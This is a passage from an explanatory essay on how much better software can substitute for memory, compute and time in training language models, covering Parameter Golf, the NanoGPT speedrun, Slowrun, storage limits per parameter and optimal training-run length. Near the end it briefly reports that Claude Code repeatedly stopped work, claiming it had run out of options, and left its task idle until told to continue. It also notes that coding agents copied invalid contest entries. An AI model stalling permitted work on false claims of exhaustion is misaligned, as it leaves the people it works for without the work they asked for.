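Several of the other gains came from using more time. The starting program cut the test text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and predicted each block separately, so it had almost no preceding text to use at the start of a block. Moving a 1,024-token window forward by 64 tokens at a time gave each prediction at least 960 tokens of preceding text. This lowered the score by 0.032 without changing the model, but it took 16 times as many runs of the network.

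Participants also ran some layers more than once. In the final design, three of the 11 layers ran three times each, so the model had 17 steps of processing but stored only 11 layers.

The best entries kept training during the test. They scored a stretch of text, adjusted the weights to predict it better, then used the adjusted weights on the next stretch. TanishGudise submitted a model with nearly the same code as the record and reported its score at each stage, where lower is better. The model scored 1.0609 with its weights at full precision and 1.0693 after rounding them. Training during the test lowered the score to 1.0567, which more than made up for the loss from rounding.

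The organisers excluded that run because a faulty script had let its training data overlap with the test text. They also excluded several late entries that had copied the script. The overlap probably made little difference to the run's score, because the model did slightly better when codemath3000 reran it on clean data with one setting changed.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar tried to work out which techniques mattered most. They collected 2,037 submissions, of which 1,430 had usable scores. For each of 84 techniques, they subtracted the average score of the submissions that used it from the average of those that didn't. Storing weights in 6 bits had an apparent benefit of 0.130, and many other techniques appeared to help about as much.

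These figures are misleading, as the two researchers acknowledge. Entries that used a technique introduced in April usually also used everything people had learned in March, so the technique looked good whether or not it helped. When the researchers compared only the 429 entries with scores below 1.10, most of the benefits shrank to about zero. That doesn't prove the techniques were useless, because if nearly every strong entry uses a technique, there are few strong entries without it to compare.

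Their clearest exception was mixing the network's predictions with counts of which words had followed which. Among the strong entries, those using one form of this still scored 0.080 better on average. But every entry in that comparison scored below 1.10, so the ones using this method must have averaged below 1.02. OpenAI never accepted a score that low, so the finding depends mostly on results it did not accept.

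leon2k2k2k explains how such results could arise. Some entries gave the possible next bytes probabilities that added up to more than one, which made the score meaningless, and correcting the error removed the gain from the most dramatic of these methods. Another participant, Maio, in *Return to the Competition*, recalls that the organisers banned one version of the counting method on 27 March, the day he published an article about his score of 0.9642 with it. A restricted version survived in the final record, so the method may help a little.

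### Distinguishing a floor from a slowdown

The record reached 1.1228 within five days, according to *OpenAI Parameter Golf* by Runpod, the company that supplied the computers. Those five days produced 60% of the total improvement, and the other 40% took more than five weeks. Entries may have been approaching the best score possible under the rules, or further gains may have become harder to find.

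A simple formula covers both cases:

score = *E* + *A* × *n*^(−*a*)

Here *n* is the research effort so far and *E* is the floor, the score that no amount of effort can beat. *A* is the distance from the floor when *n* is 1, and *a* sets how quickly that distance shrinks. If *E* is zero, the score can keep falling towards zero.

In an invented example, *E* and *A* are 1 and *a* is 0.5. The next table compares this curve with one that has no floor but has the same scores at *n* = 1 and *n* = 8.

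| Effort *n* | Floor at 1 | No floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 64 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| 1,024 | 1.03 | 0.54 |

Up to *n* = 8, the curves are never more than about 0.05 apart, and after another doubling of effort they differ by only 0.06. As with the two invented game-playing programs earlier, a short record of progress is little help in telling them apart.

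Three scores at successive doublings of effort are enough to calculate the floor, *E*, by hand. In the example, each doubling brings about 0.71 times the gain of the one before. Adding up all future gains at that rate gives the remaining improvement, and subtracting that total from the latest score gives *E*. If the second gain is at least as large as the first, the scores show no sign of a floor.

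Applying this to the Parameter Golf leaderboard, with days since the start as a rough measure of effort (18 March is day 1), gives the following results.

| Days | Best score on each day | Calculated floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 | 1.1556, 1.1248, 1.1147 | 1.11 |
| 4, 8, 16 | 1.1248, 1.1147, 1.0979 | none |
| 8, 16, 32 | 1.1147, 1.0979, 1.0714 | none |
| 11, 22, 44 | 1.1147, 1.0822, 1.0576 | 0.98 |

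After eight days, someone using this method would have concluded that nobody could get below 1.11. A participant got below 1.11 on day 14, and the record then fell by another 0.05. The estimate from the whole contest is also unstable, since using day 23 instead of day 22 moves the floor from 0.98 to 1.02.

Random variation between training runs is far too small to explain this. The formula assumes smooth progress, but the leaderboard improved in bursts, for example when participants found that larger vocabularies helped. Progress slowed early on because participants had nearly exhausted the first set of ideas.

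The result also depends on the measure of effort. OpenAI received far more entries on some days than on others. GitHub, where participants submitted their work, numbers entries and other discussions in one sequence. The record was 1.1194 at number 549, 1.1122 at number 1060 and 1.0565 at number 2135. By this measure, the second doubling of effort improved the record by almost eight times as much as the first. Money or hours of work might be better measures, but the leaderboard records neither.

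To find a floor this way, a researcher should fit the curve to the early records and check whether it predicts the later ones. The fit should also cover far more than three or four doublings of effort. The prediction of 1.11 failed here, which is a good reason to distrust the next prediction.

OpenAI ran its contest only at 16 MB, so even a reliable floor would apply only to that size. Measuring the effect of more memory would require repeating the contest at 8, 32 and 64 MB. An earlier contest, the MicroNet Challenge of 2019, set the quality a model had to reach and rewarded small size, as *MicroNet for Efficient Language Modeling* (2020) describes. Entries had to predict Wikipedia text with less uncertainty, on average, than a choice among 35 equally likely words. This design would directly measure how much memory better software saves, but the organisers added storage and arithmetic into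 one score, so an entry could also win by saving arithmetic.

*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) reports 0.76 bits per byte for a Llama model with a billion parameters and 0.66 for one with 8 billion on the same text, each with a margin of error of about 0.07. The larger model, with eight times the memory, scored about 13% better, roughly the improvement that software achieved in the Parameter Golf contest. The comparison is rough because the two models also differed in their training and Parameter Golf used a different test text, so the percentages don't show how much extra memory a software improvement is equivalent to.

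### How much a parameter can store

Another way to look for a limit is to measure how much information a network can hold. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, does this for factual knowledge. Each fact is a set of linked items, such as a country, the word "capital" and the name of a city. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on controlled collections of such facts and found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter, even after they rounded the weights to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

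Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random data, which contains no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. As they added data, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off. They repeated this with hundreds of models, from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the limit grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

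*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels. The figure therefore depends on what the model has to memorise and how researchers train it. These measurements cover only particular kinds of network and training methods, so a better method might let a model store more.

A file provably cannot hold more information than it has bits, so a weight stored in 4 bits can hold at most 4 bits of facts. Current networks store 2 bits of knowledge in an 8-bit weight, a quarter of the maximum.

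This matters most for facts that nobody could work out from other facts. A ten-digit telephone number chosen at random contains about 33 bits of information, so a directory of a million people's numbers needs at least 4.2 MB, excluding names. At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a network would need about 17 million parameters to memorise the numbers. These parameters would take up 12.5 MB if each were stored in 6 bits, which would fill most of a Parameter Golf entry and leave little room for learning English.

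Multiplication has no comparable limit, because a model that has learned its short rule can solve any number of problems without more storage. A very small model's failure to multiply 15 by 13 is therefore poor evidence of what will fit in 16 MB, since any pocket calculator can multiply them with much less memory.

A machine with little RAM can also keep facts on a disk and look up the ones it needs. Fetching one telephone number from a disk takes a few thousandths of a second, compared with 8 seconds to read a whole 4 GB network. Limits on how many facts a model can store therefore matter more when it must answer from memory than when it can look them up.

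### How few bits a weight needs

Storing weights in fewer bits leaves room for more of them, so the best precision for a fixed file size isn't obvious. A 16 MB file can hold about 21 million weights at 6 bits each, without further compression. Ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1, take about 1.6 bits each. One ternary entry in Parameter Golf had 73.7 million of them, which would take up about 14.6 MB. It scored 1.157 on 24 March, worse than the record at the time, which was 1.1194.

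Paudel and Sheshappanavar concluded that 6 bits was the best choice for this contest. On average, entries that used only 8 bits did much worse, partly because most of them came early. Ternary entries did slightly worse than the rest, and entries with one-bit weights did worse still.

The ten-minute limit may have hurt the ternary models, since a network with more than three times as many weights takes longer to train. The maker of the ternary entry says, in a comment on cocohearts's update, that a version with unlimited training time reached 1.10. If that is right, much of the shortfall came from too little training rather than too few bits. Someone who can train a model for months and then run it on a small machine might do best with fewer than 6 bits.

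The storage measurements suggest how far rounding can go without loss. If a network has memorised 3.6 bits of random data per parameter, no method can save it at 3 bits per parameter without losing some of that data. A network that is far from full may lose nothing at 3 bits. Models that have learned more facts for their size should therefore be harder to round without loss, and their recall of rare facts should suffer first.

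### Progress at a fixed size

Models of a given size have nevertheless improved quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this with capability density. A model's density is the estimated number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores on standard tests, divided by its actual number of parameters. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

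*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that density doubled about every 3.3 months among 29 openly available models. At that rate, a model released a year later needs only a twelfth as many parameters to reach the same scores. A model that takes about 320 MB would then match an 8-billion-parameter model from a year earlier that takes 4 GB at 4 bits.

This trend can't continue for long for some abilities, such as recalling facts. Three years at the same rate would shrink a model by a factor of about 1,900, so a model with 3.6 million parameters would match one that had 7 billion. Even at 16 bits each, 3.6 million parameters contain only 58 million bits. If the older model had stored as many facts as it could, it would have held 14 billion bits of them by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, about 240 times what any training method could fit into the smaller model.

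At a fixed size, factual knowledge probably improves more slowly than other abilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes how to estimate a model's parameter count from the facts it knows, when outsiders can question the model but not inspect it. Such an estimate makes sense only if a model's factual knowledge depends mainly on its size, rather than on how recent its training methods are. Earlier studies that the paper cites found that larger models hold more facts.

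The storage experiments support the same conclusion. Better training can teach a network of the same size a more useful rule, but it can do little to fit in more telephone numbers once the network is full. The paper also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters, or a terabyte at 8 bits each. A laptop with less storage than that might become much better at mathematics through new software but still be unable to reproduce the whole database.

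The densing law also depends heavily on the tests used to measure density. *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's ability absolutely, and that density is only a relative measure. Developers choose training data with popular tests in mind, which raises measured density without necessarily making the model better at other things. The 3.3-month doubling time for density therefore may not match the rate at which memory requirements fall for a particular job.

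### What small models owe to large ones

Some of the improvement in small models comes from distillation, which trains them to imitate larger ones, as Tesla reportedly did for its older cars. A sceptic could therefore argue that software hasn't really replaced hardware, because the large model first had to be trained on a great many processors.

The densing law doesn't answer this objection, because it compares finished models without separating out what they gained from larger ones. Meta, for example, made the billion-parameter Llama model by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate larger Llama models. Its score of 0.76 bits per byte may therefore be better than a model of its size could achieve after training on text alone. If so, comparing it with the 8-billion-parameter model understates the benefit of the extra memory.

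Distillation doesn't improve every ability either. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its own large reasoning model. This version scored 0.93 bits per byte, compared with 0.66 for the original. DeepSeek's training was meant to improve reasoning, and it evidently made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Like any other training, distillation also doesn't change the limit on how many bits a model can store.

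Parameter Golf is better evidence of progress without distillation. Its rules fixed the training text and limited training to ten minutes, so participants couldn't spend months training a large model and then train a small one on its answers. The web pages in FineWeb may include some text written by AI, but the starting model was trained on the same collection. The improvement from 1.2244 to 1.0565 therefore can't come from distillation of larger models. It is modest compared with the gains reported for the densing law, but the measures are too different to say how much of the gap distillation explains.

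An experiment could settle this for a given task. Researchers would train the same small network twice for equally long, once on ordinary text and once on the outputs of a large "teacher" model. The difference in performance would be the teacher's contribution, and repeating the experiment with teachers of several sizes would show how large the teacher must be. Whether that contribution should count depends on the purpose, as with the trained networks in chess.

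Large models did contribute to Parameter Golf through AI coding agents, programs that run on them and can write and test code. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* says that the vast majority of participants mentioned using such agents. The agents made experiments easier and spread good ideas quickly, but they also copied invalid entries. Only some of the code in the 16 MB file had to come from a large model, but people without access to such models would probably have taken longer to find the same improvements.

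## Measuring what more waiting time buys

A machine with enough memory for a program can often make up for a slow processor by running longer. How much this helps depends on whether people are waiting for training to finish or for an answer.

### Two kinds of waiting

Eight H100s can now train a language model with 124 million parameters in less than 80 seconds. If they run at half their peak speed, they perform roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations in that time. A 100 MHz 486 that spends 25 cycles on each pair of one multiplication and one addition would need about 1,200 years to perform the same number of operations.

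Running the finished model takes only about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so the 486 would produce a token every half minute if it could fetch the weights fast enough. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about two and a half hours. A patient user in 1994 could have tolerated that wait if someone else had supplied the trained model.

Waiting longer can make up for slow hardware only if the answer is still useful when it arrives. A car's computer must respond before the car reaches the obstacle, and a forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it arrives the day after tomorrow. Demand sets a second limit, even when nobody is in a hurry. The 486 could give at most nine such answers a day, so if ten people a day had questions, the queue would keep growing.

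Training seldom has a deadline of this kind, but better machines and methods appear during a slow run, so a rival who starts later may finish first.

### A race to train the same model

In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program that trained a 124-million-parameter model in 45 minutes on eight H100s. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest founded by Keller Jordan, people try to reach the same result as fast as possible on the same type of machine, so their times directly measure how much software alone can shorten training.

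The target is a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb web text that the model did not see in training. Loss is calculated like the Parameter Golf score, but with natural logarithms and averaged per token instead of per byte. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens.

By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and made training 31 times faster. The last two rows below come from a submission by the student blogger djdumpling and two Yale classmates, and from BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*, which reports a run by an automated research system.

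| Date | Training time | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 1 |
| January 2025 | about 3 min | 15 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 min 20 s | 19 |
| March 2026 | 86 s | 31 |
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | 33 |
| June 2026 | 77.5 s | 35 |

At first the time halved about every two months. It then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, and some observers mistakenly thought the contest had reached its limit. The time did halve again, but that took more than a year. People would also have been wrong to think Parameter Golf had reached its limit after its first week.

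BestHub also reports that the automated system closed 18% of the gap between the best human record, 79.7 seconds, and "the hardware limit", which would put the limit at about 67 seconds. That limit holds only for a given amount of calculation, so a method that learned the same thing with less calculation would lower it.

### Two years of records or seven years of research

A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, which greatly overstates the pace of research. Karpathy's program reproduced GPT-2, a model from 2019, so contestants began by adding improvements that other researchers had already published.

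An AI-assisted classification of the records gives some idea of how much this mattered. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere account for a factor of 6.7 and adapted ideas for 3.0, which together make a factor of 20. Ideas invented for the contest account for a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an idea invented for the contest, compared with a third of the later ones.

Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the whole gain comes to about 1.6 times a year, close to the 1.7 times a year by which the compute needed to match AlexNet fell. The speedrun holds the training text constant, so it leaves out gains from better text. Those might add another factor of ten over the seven years and raise the rate to a little over 2.2 times a year, but the evidence for this is much weaker because OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-2.

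Training costs have fallen faster than better software alone would explain, because hardware improved too. Willison (2026) reproduces Karpathy's figures for the largest version of GPT-2, which took 168 hours and about $43,000 to train in 2019. In January 2026 Karpathy beat its score on a set of 22 tests with a training run that took 3.04 hours and about $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 590, or about 2.5 per year. If cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of ten, software accounts for the remaining factor of about 60, or 1.8 per year.

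Training takes less time if the program does less calculation or does the same calculation faster. By estimates from the NanoGPT records, almost all the gain came from less calculation, and only a factor of about 1.1 came from faster execution. Faster execution added little partly because Karpathy's starting program already used the hardware well.

*Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar race, with a less polished start, to train a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Training time fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, a factor of 81. The number of practice tables fell from 80,576 to 3,648, a factor of 22, so the computer must also have processed each table nearly four times as fast. The starting program handled one table at a time at high numerical precision, which left plenty of room for ordinary engineering to speed it up.

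Very fast runs can also make improvements in learning hard to measure. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a contest to train networks that make predictions from linked databases. The training time on one H200 processor fell from over 41 minutes to 305.63 seconds, but 60% of that record time was spent checking whether the network had reached the target. The network was already well past the target at the first check, after 100 updates, so nobody knows how much earlier it got there. Further improvements in learning would therefore barely reduce the recorded time.

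### Methods that suit a short race

The NanoGPT record program is tuned so closely that it barely meets the loss limit of 3.28. On eight H200s, djdumpling and the two classmates measured an average loss of 3.2794. Cutting 30 of its 1,440 scheduled training steps saved 1.6 seconds but raised the loss to 3.2832, so the run failed. They then added a small correction to how the network combines information from different tokens. With it, the shorter run passed and was still 0.55 seconds faster than the original.

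Differences between machines can easily exceed gains of this size. The previous record program took about 81.8 seconds on the official machine and 85.9 on eight H100s that the students rented elsewhere. A recent record is therefore meaningful only if the new program and the one it beat run on the same machine.

Many of the students' failures may be due more to the shortness of the race than to the methods. Several optimisers, which are rules for adjusting the weights, rely on slow averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful. Starting with short texts and lengthening them during training saved calculation, but the software had to prepare new machine code at every change, which took longer than the training time saved. In a month-long run, that preparation would be a negligible share of the total time.

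Some of the speedrun's inventions have been used outside it. Developers later used Muon, an optimiser from its third record, to help train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But the contest uses only one small model, so it can't show which of its other techniques would work in a large one.

### Slow training with little data

Slowrun, a contest run by the research company Q Labs, limits training data to 100 million tokens of FineWeb but allows far more computing time than the speedrun does. Contestants therefore use very different methods.

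A speedrunner wants a small model that learns quickly from fresh text. Slowrun's standard model has 1.8 billion parameters, or 18 for every token of training text. The usual advice for saving compute is nearly the reverse, about 20 tokens for every parameter. A model this large relative to its training text can memorise the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere, so contestants have to prevent memorisation.

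Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They found that adding parameters or repeating the data eventually made models worse on new text. Weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, largely solved this, but the best setting was 30 times the usual one. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further.

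In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to produce many models, whose predictions can then be averaged, with less computation. They repeatedly raise and lower how much each training step changes the model, and save a copy at the end of each cycle. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before. After training, they use text that none of the copies has trained on to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions.

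| Method | Passes through the data | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models trained separately | 256 | 3.048 |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 |
| q0 | 960 | 2.987 |

q0 matched the separately trained models after about 56 passes. Training 4.6 times as long, to 256 passes, lowered the loss by another 0.044. Training nearly four times as long again lowered it by only 0.016.

The longest run performed about as well as Slowrun's basic program would with 12.9 times as much text. This gain is no use to somebody short of computing time, and the speedrun's gains would do little for somebody short of text. Anyone who claims that software has made training ten times more efficient therefore needs to specify which resource it saves.

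### The longest sensible training run

Suppose a developer must finish a model by a fixed date and can spend a fixed amount on chips. The developer has to keep the same chips and software throughout the run, so starting later means better ones but less time for training.

If tools improve at a continuous yearly rate *g*, tools from *L* years before the finishing date are worse than those on the date by a factor of *e*^(*gL*). A run of length *L* therefore yields

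effective compute = constant × *L* × *e*^(−*gL*)

Starting a day earlier adds a day of calculation but makes all the other days slightly less productive. The slope of this curve is proportional to (1 − *gL*)*e*^(−*gL*), which is zero when *L* = 1/*g*. Lengthening the run helps up to that point and does harm beyond it.

With fourfold improvement a year, *g* = ln 4, or about 1.39, so the best length is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. With tenfold improvement a year, it is 5.2 months. The peak is quite flat, as the figures for fourfold improvement show.

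| Length of run | Effective compute compared with the best run |
|---|---|
| 2.2 months | 53% |
| 4.3 months | 82% |
| 8.7 months | 100% |
| 17.3 months | 74% |
| 34.6 months | 20% |

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, introduced this calculation in *The longest training run* (2022). They also considered developers whose budgets grow while they wait.

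| What improves | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budget | 6.5 months |
| The same, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

The last row, added in 2026, is longer than the one above it because a developer who can add chips later has less reason to wait for a bigger budget. The software is still fixed from the start.

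These figures used an old estimate of software progress from image recognition. Epoch AI later assumed that software improves by a factor of 3 each year and hardware by a factor of 1.35, which together make a factor of about 4. This gave a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Most of that uncertainty comes from software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of software progress for language models, ranging from about 2.8 to 4 times a year. With the same hardware trend, the lowest estimate limits runs to about 9 months and the highest to about 7. The speedrun's 1.6 times a year would give nearly 16 months, so anyone who believes that small contest reflects progress in general should expect much longer runs to be worthwhile.

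### Whether developers follow the formula

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compares Epoch's original model with 95 past training runs. The longest lasted six months, which is within all but the strictest of the model's limits. But developers did not seem to have chosen their start dates as the model assumes. On average they used processors that were two and a half years out of date, at roughly twice the cost per calculation of the best available. Longer runs would also be expected to use less efficient hardware if developers were trading run length against efficiency, but they did not.

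New chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. A developer who buys chips a month before the deadline can also use them for the next model, but the formula assigns them no value once training ends.

In a later reply to this criticism, Epoch says that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and customers they lose by releasing late. It still expects a limit of about a year to hold. Large runs such as the one for Meta's Llama 3 took up to 90 days. With fourfold yearly improvement, a 90-day run would yield about two thirds of the effective compute of a run of the best length.

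Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and projected that they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so that growth may slow once runs stop getting longer.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* raised the more basic objection that developers regularly save a partly trained model and can resume training with new software. One commenter compared this with the Human Genome Project, which switched to a faster way of reading DNA and finished its first draft at about the same time as a rival.

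If a developer spends the same amount every month and can adopt every improvement immediately, an earlier start always helps, but the early months add little because the software is much worse then. A run of length *L* achieves 1 − *e*^(−*gL*) of what an endless run would. At fourfold yearly improvement, that is 63% after 8.7 months and 86% after 17.3. Few people would wait the extra 8.7 months if they could release something sooner. Real developers are somewhere between the two cases, since some improvements can be applied to a half-trained model and others, such as a new network design, usually require starting again.

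### When more chips do not shorten the wait

The formula breaks down completely when developers rent chips. Prices fall over time, so under the formula a developer could wait until the last hour before the deadline and rent an enormous number of the newest chips. Training can't be squeezed into that hour because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

In each step, the computer processes a batch of text, works out how to change the weights and applies the change. More chips can handle a larger batch in the same time, which gives a more reliable estimate of the right change. Once the estimate is reliable, though, enlarging the batch hardly helps. A common approximation is

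steps needed = *S* × (1 + *b*/*B*)

where *B* is the batch size, *S* is the smallest possible number of steps, and *b* is the batch size at which training takes twice that number. The next table uses invented values, with *S* at 1,000 and *b* at a million tokens. Each chip handles 250,000 tokens per step.

| Chips | Steps | Speed-up | Total calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
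| 16 | 1,250 | 4 | 4 |
| 64 | 1,063 | 4.7 | 13.6 |

Going from 16 chips to 64 saves only 15% of the time and more than triples the cost. Adding chips can't make the run more than five times as fast as it is on one chip unless the chips also split up the calculation within each step, which makes them exchange results more often.

Better software can reduce the number of training steps. The speedrun has a separate track for this, which has no time limit and lets contestants change only the optimiser and a few related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a human record of 2,990 steps in May 2026, which AI agents lowered to 2,930. By August a person had submitted a claim of 2,600, which is 21% below the well-tuned starting point of 3,290. This saving is far smaller than the gains in total training time. The two tracks have different rules, but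 the comparison suggests that steps that must run one after another are harder to cut than the rest of the work.

Communication between chips lengthens each step. Suppose a network has 100 layers and its chips exchange results four times per layer. At 10 microseconds per exchange, this adds 4 milliseconds to a step, or 33 minutes over 500,000 steps. If each exchange had to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre, which takes about 5 milliseconds, the added time would be almost 12 days.

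Developers can avoid most of this delay by giving each site a complete copy of the network and combining the changes once per step, but then the amount of data becomes the problem. The changes for a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, total 2 TB. Sending them over a link that carries a terabit a second takes 16 seconds, or about three months over 500,000 steps. Sites can compress the changes or combine them less often, but the model may then learn less from each step.

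Reducing the data exchanged between chips helps even on the speedrun's eight H100s, where a step takes about 55 milliseconds. One record came from updating the weights tied to the vocabulary only every second step, which halved the data the chips had to exchange for those weights.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Developers can more easily use the extra chips to train larger models, or several models at once, than to finish training the same small model sooner.

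### Longer thinking before an answer

A trained language model can also use more time on each question. Many models now write out intermediate steps before answering, and each token of this reasoning takes as long to produce as a token of the answer. At 25 tokens a second, the speed of the machine in the previous section, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take nearly seven minutes. For a model like Llama 3.1 8B, they also add 1.3 GB to the cache, so memory as well as time can limit how much the model reasons.

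A model can also use the time to try the same question repeatedly. The gain depends on whether anything can check the answers. If each attempt has a probability *p* of being right, at least one of *k* independent attempts is right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If a program can recognise the correct answer, for example by testing computer code, one right attempt is enough. Without a checker, the system can choose the most common answer, but this helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong answer.

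For example, a test might have 100 questions with two possible answers each. The model has a 70% chance of correctly answering each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 20. It always gets the last 20 wrong.

| Attempts per question | Correct by majority vote | Correct with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 |
| 3 | 51 | 72 |
| 9 | 56 | 79 |
| 99 | 60 | 80 |

Voting can get at most 60 questions right, because on the others extra attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win. The checker raises the limit to 80. Both limits apply only to this model and this way of using time, so a better model, or one that can look things up, could exceed them on the same machine.

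The Slowrun experiments provide a real example of such flattening. Mandal and colleagues got their best predictions by averaging 128 saved models, but averaging 16 was only slightly worse. Anyone using all 128 would do eight times as much calculation per prediction for very little. (With 1.8 billion parameters in each, they would also need 230 GB to store them all at one byte per parameter.)

### Letting AI agents work for days

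When a task lets a system check its own work, results can keep improving over much longer waits. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which 18 AI models worked on the speedrun's step-counting track. Each agent started from 3,290 steps, with eight H200s and no internet access. It could repeatedly propose a change, train the small network and check the loss.

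| Model | Steps removed in the first 24 hours | Steps removed after that | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 284 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 125 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 195 | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 110 | 162 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 118 | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 190 | 42 | 3.4 days |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 50 | 8 | 3.7 days |

Every model in the table gained less per day after the first day. Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and an average of 37 a day after that. But the gains leveled off at very different points. Muse Spark 1.1 gained almost nothing from nearly three more days, while Opus 4.8 removed more steps in its second and third days together than in its first.

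A user with a weak model could not have caught up by waiting longer. Fable 5 did better in one day than GPT-5.6 Sol did in six days. Prime Intellect found that giving the models equal numbers of experiments instead of equal hours barely changed their ranking. The stronger models repeated promising tests before deciding, and revisited rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed.

The table probably somewhat overstates the benefit of waiting. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued the best one after 24 hours if it seemed promising. An average run might have gained less. The results are also noisy, and much of each day went to training the small network rather than to the agent's thinking.

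In the company's earlier experiment, in May, two agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods, but when the organisers demanded new ideas, neither improved on the starting point. One of them, Claude Code, repeatedly stopped after reporting that it had run out of options, once leaving its task idle for two and a half hours until somebody told it to continue.

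## Checking whether a software gain depends on a large compute budget

The speedrun uses one small model, so its methods might save more or less compute on a slow home computer or in a data centre. In chess, the saving from better software grew with the level of play. The same may be true of training methods, but researchers can find out only by measuring the saving at more than one compute budget.

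### A gain that changes with the budget

If an old training method needs compute *C* to reach some result and a new method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*), then *f*(*C*) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. For example, if *f* is 4 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the new method matches the old one's result with 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Most studies report *f* at only one budget. That is enough if *f* is the same at every budget, but if *f* rises or falls with *C*, the gain is scale-dependent.

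Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared two designs of language model in this way. An LSTM, a leading design until about 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. For both, loss falls as compute grows:

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

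*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The group set it at 1.9 for both designs. The latest version of the paper, from autumn 2026, gives *A* = 39.7 and *a* = 0.067 for the LSTM, and *A* = 86.2 and *a* = 0.093 for a modern transformer. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the transformer's compute gives

*f*(*C*) ≈ 0.00024 × *C*^0.28

The exponent is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's budget grows tenfold. If the two slopes were equal, the exponent would be zero and the gain would be the same at every budget.

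| LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

Somebody who read about the 340-fold gain and expected it at 10¹⁶ FLOP would be wrong by a factor of nearly 50. (The last two rows also extend the curves well beyond the experiments.)

The 100 MHz 486 from the previous section could perform about 2 × 10¹³ operations in a month. At that budget the formula gives a gain of 1.3, so the transformer would hardly have helped anyone training a language model at home in 1994. This figure is only a rough illustration, because it extrapolates the curves to a budget 500 times smaller than any the group used to fit them. It also applies only to training, not to running a finished model.

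### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

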